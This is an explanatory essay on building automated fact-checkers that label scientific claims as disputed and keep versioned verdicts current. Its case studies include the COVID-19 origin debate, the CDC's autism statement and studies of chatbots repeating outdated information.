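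Disagreement between experts seems to reduce trust more than a numerical range does. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none in experiments, while reports of conflict among scientists tended to have negative effects. Hiding a real dispute would prevent that loss of trust only until readers heard about it elsewhere. A fact-checker can limit the loss by explaining exactly what the experts disagree about.

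Being open about weaknesses can increase trust among sceptics. *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (Kerr et al., 2022) compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that disclosed uncertainties. People who began with neutral or negative views found the balanced messages more trustworthy. For nuclear power, however, the persuasive message produced more support even though readers trusted it less. A developer who measures only whether readers accept a verdict could therefore choose the less trusted version.

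### How readers take the word "disputed"

Many readers already know "disputed" as a warning. In 2016, Facebook began adding a "Disputed" tag to stories that fact-checkers had found false, and it dropped the tag a year later. Katherine Clayton and colleagues compared that wording with "Rated false" in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020). Without a tag, 29 per cent of people rated false headlines as somewhat or very accurate. The share fell to 19 per cent with "Disputed" and 16 per cent with "Rated false".

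In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, labeling false headlines "Disputed" reduced belief in them almost as much as labeling them "Rated false". That was useful for Facebook, because the headlines were false, but it is a problem for a fact-checker that uses "disputed" for open scientific questions. Readers may take the word as a polite way of saying "false". The experiment did not test claims that experts really dispute, so it doesn't show how large this misunderstanding would be.

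Warning labels also affect people who distrust fact-checkers, so a badly chosen label can mislead them too. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments in *Fact-checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers* and found that warnings cut belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent overall, and by about 13 per cent among people with the least trust in fact-checkers.

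### A display for the depression claim

The display below presents the claim record in a form a parent could read in a minute. The 70 per cent figure comes from that record and is invented.

| Heading | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | Teenagers who use social media for more than two hours a day have more depressive symptoms in later years |
| Verdict | **Disputed: large studies conflict.** The claim could still turn out to be true or false. |
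| What did the studies find? | Melbourne, 1,195 people: about six more cases of high symptoms per 100 after a year, compared with under an hour a day. Sweden, more than 3,000 people: time spent did not predict mental health over five years. |
| What do experts think? | The search found no survey on this claim. On a broader question, the overall effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents' mental health, 67% of one panel said it depends, 26% said negative and 4% said positive. |
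| How good is the evidence? | Very low certainty, on a scale of very low, low, moderate and high. This is the software's own estimate. New studies could easily change the picture. |
| How sure is the software? | 70% sure that "disputed" is the right verdict. This is not the chance that the claim is true. |

The verdict includes its reason because readers could take "disputed" alone to mean "false". The two findings follow on the same page because people in Warren and colleagues' experiment relied most on evidence they could open without leaving the page. The expert figures appear without quotations from either side, to avoid false balance.

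The display shows the software's confidence last and explains what it means, because this number is the least informative about teenagers and the easiest to misread. The names of universities and journals appear only in the full record, which readers can open, so that an institution's reputation doesn't make the software's own estimate seem more authoritative.

Nobody has tested this layout. A developer could show it to one group of parents and "Disputed, 70%" to another, then ask both groups how likely the claim is to be true, how good the evidence is and how sure the software is. If parents answer "70 per cent" to the first question, the display has failed, even if they say they trust it.

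## How verdicts are kept up to date as expert positions change

The "disputed" verdict on the depression claim describes the evidence as it stood on 5 December 2026. A new analysis of the Melbourne and Swedish studies could overturn it next month, and readers of an undated verdict couldn't tell that it was out of date. Expert positions can also shift gradually, as physicists' support for rival theories of superconductivity did over decades. A fact-checker therefore has to store each verdict as one version in a series and decide in advance what will trigger a new check.

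### What a versioned verdict contains

A claim record already has room for dates, evidence and expert positions. To keep it current, the system also has to mark which evidence the verdict depends on. For the depression claim, this means the Melbourne and Swedish studies, because removing either one would end the conflict. Removing Capraro's panel would not change the verdict. If a journal retracts a marked study, the system can find every verdict that depends on it and recheck them together.

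| Event that triggers a recheck | How the system could notice it | What to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| A retraction or correction | A daily comparison with the Retraction Watch database, which is free to use | Every verdict that depends on the paper |
| A new systematic review | A monthly search | Evidence certainty |
| A revised guideline or official statement | A comparison of the live page with a saved copy | Whether the institution cites new evidence |
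| A survey or open letter from experts | A monthly search | Expert agreement |
| A year without any of these | The date of the last search | Whether the old search terms still find the right studies |

After each recheck, the system saves a new version even if the verdict is the same, so readers can see how recently the verdict was checked. The old versions stay public, and each change comes with a reason, because correcting a misreading of old studies should affect a reader's trust in the fact-checker very differently from updating a verdict when new studies appear.

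### Living systematic reviews

Medical reviewers have had to keep their conclusions up to date for longer than fact-checkers have. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews for *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007). Evidence important enough to call for an update appeared within 5.5 years for half of the reviews, within two years for 23 per cent, and by the day of publication for 7 per cent.

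In 2014, Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review, which its authors update continually. They typically repeat the search every month, check any new studies against the original criteria, and publish a new version if the results change the estimate or its certainty. This takes a lot of work, so Elliott and colleagues recommend it only when the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain and new research is likely. Monthly searches are therefore justified for the depression claim, which meets all three conditions, but not for the claim that the world is flat.

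The World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs shows how much a date can matter. In November 2020, the guideline panel advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, the panel suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospitalization, and that September it extended the advice to some severely ill patients. A fact-checker that had stored "the WHO advises against remdesivir" without a date or patient group would have given some readers the wrong advice within 17 months.

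### The origin of COVID-19

The hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory combines at least two claims: that scientists engineered the virus, and that a laboratory accident started the pandemic, possibly with a natural virus that researchers had collected. Evidence against engineering does little to rule out an accident, but early fact-checks often treated the two claims as one. In February 2020, a Washington Post headline called Senator Tom Cotton's suggestion of a laboratory origin a "conspiracy theory that was already debunked". The newspaper removed "conspiracy theory" and "debunked" 15 months later, explaining that nobody had determined where the virus came from.

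The PolitiFact article that later lost its "Pants on Fire" rating was about whether the coronavirus was engineered. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) wrote that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation, but acknowledged that a virus under study could still have escaped from a laboratory. The ruling omits that qualification. The article also lists more than 30 sources without marking the few that the ruling depended on. When researchers began to dispute whether the genome could rule out manipulation, most of the other sources were irrelevant to that dispute.

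PolitiFact's note of 17 May 2021 contains much of what a version history should include. It gives the date, the reason and a new status, "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", and the original article remains in full below it. But PolitiFact also removed the article from its database, so software that looked up the claim there would find no verdict rather than a revised one.

Facebook changed its policy nine days later. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a post by one of its executives (Rosen, 2020), contains a dated log of the company's rules. On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May, after 107 days, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that the change came as President Biden ordered aides to find answers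 about the virus's origin.

Rosen had called every claim on the February list "debunked". The list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the evidence against that claim was much stronger. If Facebook had stored the certainty of the evidence on each claim, it could have seen which one was more likely to need revising.

When a fact-checker revises a verdict, the copies of that verdict also have to be updated. In March 2020, Facebook used about 4,000 fact-checking articles to put warnings on about 40 million posts, or roughly 10,000 per article, partly by using software to find duplicates. A fact-checker that corrected only its own page could leave thousands of outdated warnings elsewhere. Each copy should therefore link to the claim record, and the platform displaying it should check that record for a newer version.

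The next table gives the verdicts that a cautious fact-checker could have published at the time.

| Date | What experts or officials had published | "Scientists engineered the virus" | "A laboratory accident started the pandemic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | A genome analysis in *Nature Medicine* argued against engineering. US intelligence agencies agreed, but were still examining an accident | Refuted, low certainty | Insufficient evidence |
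| March 2021 | A joint WHO–China team called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general asked for further investigation | Refuted, low certainty | Disputed |
| May 2021 | Eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that natural and laboratory origins both remained viable | Disputed | Disputed |
| August 2021 | Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, and one agency a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. Most agencies doubted engineering, with low confidence | Disputed, most agencies against | Disputed |
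| July 2022 | Two papers in *Science* linked the earliest known cases to a market that sold live animals | Disputed, most agencies against | Disputed, with more evidence against |
| February 2023 | News reports revealed that the US Department of Energy now favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence | Disputed, most agencies against | Disputed |
| January 2025 | The CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence | Disputed, most agencies against | Disputed |
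| June 2025 | A WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but could not exclude a laboratory one because China had not shared key information | Disputed, most agencies against | Disputed |

These verdicts are easier to write with hindsight, but the distinction between engineering and an accident was public by April 2020. Readers of a dated "insufficient evidence" verdict on an accident would have known that nobody yet had the information to settle the question. Fact-checkers could later have updated that verdict to "disputed" without withdrawing anything.

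Keeping "insufficient evidence" throughout could also be justified, because the records that might settle the question are missing. "Disputed" fits better from 2021, when informed experts and agencies were openly reaching opposite conclusions. With either label, the verdict would have stayed the same after May 2021 while the evidence and the agencies' positions kept changing, so readers who saw only the label would have missed most of those changes.

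The label could also create false balance. In a survey published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. The record should show those figures beside the verdict. It should also store the CIA's "more likely" under claim probability and its "low confidence" under evidence certainty. A headline that the CIA "believes" the laboratory hypothesis omits the agency's low confidence.

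### When an institution changes its statement but the evidence stays the same

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created the opposite problem on 19 November 2025. Its *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) had said that no links had been found between any vaccine ingredients and autism. The agency replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. Good Morning America reported that the new wording reflected earlier claims by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

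Even identifying the CDC's position was difficult for software. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. The agency explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. Software that extracted only the heading would have recorded the opposite of the position stated in the text below it.

The new wording also sets a standard that no study could meet, since research can put an upper limit on the size of an effect but can't prove it is exactly zero. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the autism rate of those who didn't. The plausible range was 0.85 to 1.02, so an increase of more than 2 per cent was unlikely. Children get that vaccine after their first birthday, whereas the CDC's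 statement is about infant vaccines. But another Danish study, published in July 2025, covered 1.2 million children and found no higher autism rate among those who had received more aluminium from vaccines by the age of two.

Autism researchers objected to the CDC page within days. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025) quotes the psychiatrist Eric Fombonne, who criticised the page for citing fringe studies with poor methods. In a joint letter published by the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2025), health organisations told senators that recent federal statements conflicted with the scientific consensus.

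A system can handle this by storing the institution's position and the verdict on the evidence in separate fields.

| Date | What the CDC published | Change in the evidence | Verdict on "vaccines cause autism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | No links found | None | Refuted |
| 19 November 2025 | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based | No new study establishing a link | Refuted |
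| July 2026 | A revised page that still calls the statement not evidence-based | No new study establishing a link | Refuted |

The CDC's July revision of its autism statement, reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026), shows why the system should save the exact wording each time. A record that said only "The CDC changed its page" could suggest that the agency had returned to its earlier position. In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

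When the CDC changes a statement, a fact-checker should still recheck the claim, because the agency might have found new evidence. The fact-checker should change the verdict only if it finds new evidence, a flaw in the old evidence or a wider shift among people who study the question. In May 2021, there was little new evidence that COVID-19 had a laboratory origin, but scientists with relevant expertise had publicly argued that the question was open. In November 2025, the CDC changed its position, and researchers in the field rejected the change.

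The fact-checker also has to decide how far to trust the agency's other pages. Maureen Durkin, a population health researcher, told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's other information on autism was accurate and helpful. Fombonne said he would trust new CDC findings only if the agency specified its analyses in advance and released all the data and code. A single reliability score for the whole agency would hide this difference, so the fact-checker should score sources by topic and date.

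Verdicts may also need to change when a study they rely on is retracted. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the 1998 paper that began the modern scare about vaccines and autism. In June, Walker (2026) reported in *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized* that journals or others were withdrawing or questioning three studies that Kennedy had favoured. A system that records which studies its stored verdicts and official statements depend on could check at once whether any of them relied on those three.

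### How current chatbots handle change

Chatbots often present old information as current. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

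Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers did not reflect a change in a policy or figure, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. One model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Timeliness and consistency can conflict. If a rule changes in week five of a ten-week test, a chatbot that gives the same answer throughout is consistent, but its answer should have changed with the rule. A tester therefore has to compare answers given while the facts were the same, and separately measure how long each model takes to update its answer after a change. The questions also differ from the depression claim because a new policy usually has a start date, while a shift in scientific opinion rarely does.

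Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found 39 major errors over five months. Some models gave correct answers after the charity published a fact-check, while others continued to give misinformation. The consumer group Which? found similar problems with money questions. ChatGPT directed people to a pensions service that no longer existed, and two other tools quoted capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024.

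For *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Juraj Vladika, Mahdi Dhaini and Florian Matthes built 16,501 medical questions from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight language models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. One likely reason is that years of papers and web pages reflect the earlier view of a treatment, while only a few may report the reversal.

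Models can also miss retractions. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to judge the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the concerns. When they asked whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true, the model answered positively about two thirds of the time.

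Newer models with web search probably do better than GPT-4o mini, which is old and small. But a search can return an outdated version of a review as easily as the current one, and copies of retracted papers often stay online without a warning. A fact-checker should look up each paper's status in a database instead of relying on the model to detect updates and retractions.

### How quickly to react

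Suppose the evidence on a claim changes enough to alter the verdict once every five years. A system that checks once a year will take six months on average to detect the change, so its verdict will be out of date about 10 per cent of the time. Monthly checks cut that to less than 1 per cent. But monthly checks with a search as thorough as ProClaim's would use roughly 7 to 14 million tokens a year for each claim, which is too many for claims that rarely change.

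Checking more often also creates more chances to be misled. Suppose a treatment has no effect and researchers test the accumulated data after every new batch, using the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14 per cent after five tests and 19 per cent after ten. A fact-checker that returned "supported" as soon as a pooled result became significant would make the same mistake.

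Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients, shows how fast expert positions can change. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked the drug to more deaths. The WHO paused its trial of the drug within days, then resumed it on 3 June after researchers questioned the study's data. Three of the study's authors retracted it the next day because they could not verify the data. A day later, researchers running a large British trial announced that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. An automated fact-checker that followed every headline could have changed its verdict several times in two weeks.

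Waiting for official bodies to change their positions can also leave verdicts out of date. In March 2020, the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". That July, 239 scientists backed an appeal to recognise airborne spread, but the WHO did not clearly use the word "airborne" on its public information page until December 2021. A fact-checker that waited for the WHO would have been about 17 months behind those scientists.

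Two thresholds can prevent some needless verdict changes. Suppose a system's probability for "supported" moves from 0.78 to 0.81, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.77 as studies appear. With a single threshold of 0.8, the verdict changes four times. If the system adopts "supported" at 0.8 and drops it only below 0.7, the verdict changes once. However, two claims with the same probability of 0.75 could then have different verdicts because of their histories, so the system should display the probability too.

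A fact-checker can also tell readers about new evidence before deciding whether to change the verdict. It could add "A large new study appeared on 3 December; we are reviewing it" within a day, then take several weeks to assess the study. When a paper is retracted, the system can remove it and recalculate the verdict immediately, because there is no new evidence to assess. Possible dangers also justify a quick response. If a new study suggests that a common drug causes heart failure, a prompt warning marked "unconfirmed" may do far less harm than saying nothing for a month.
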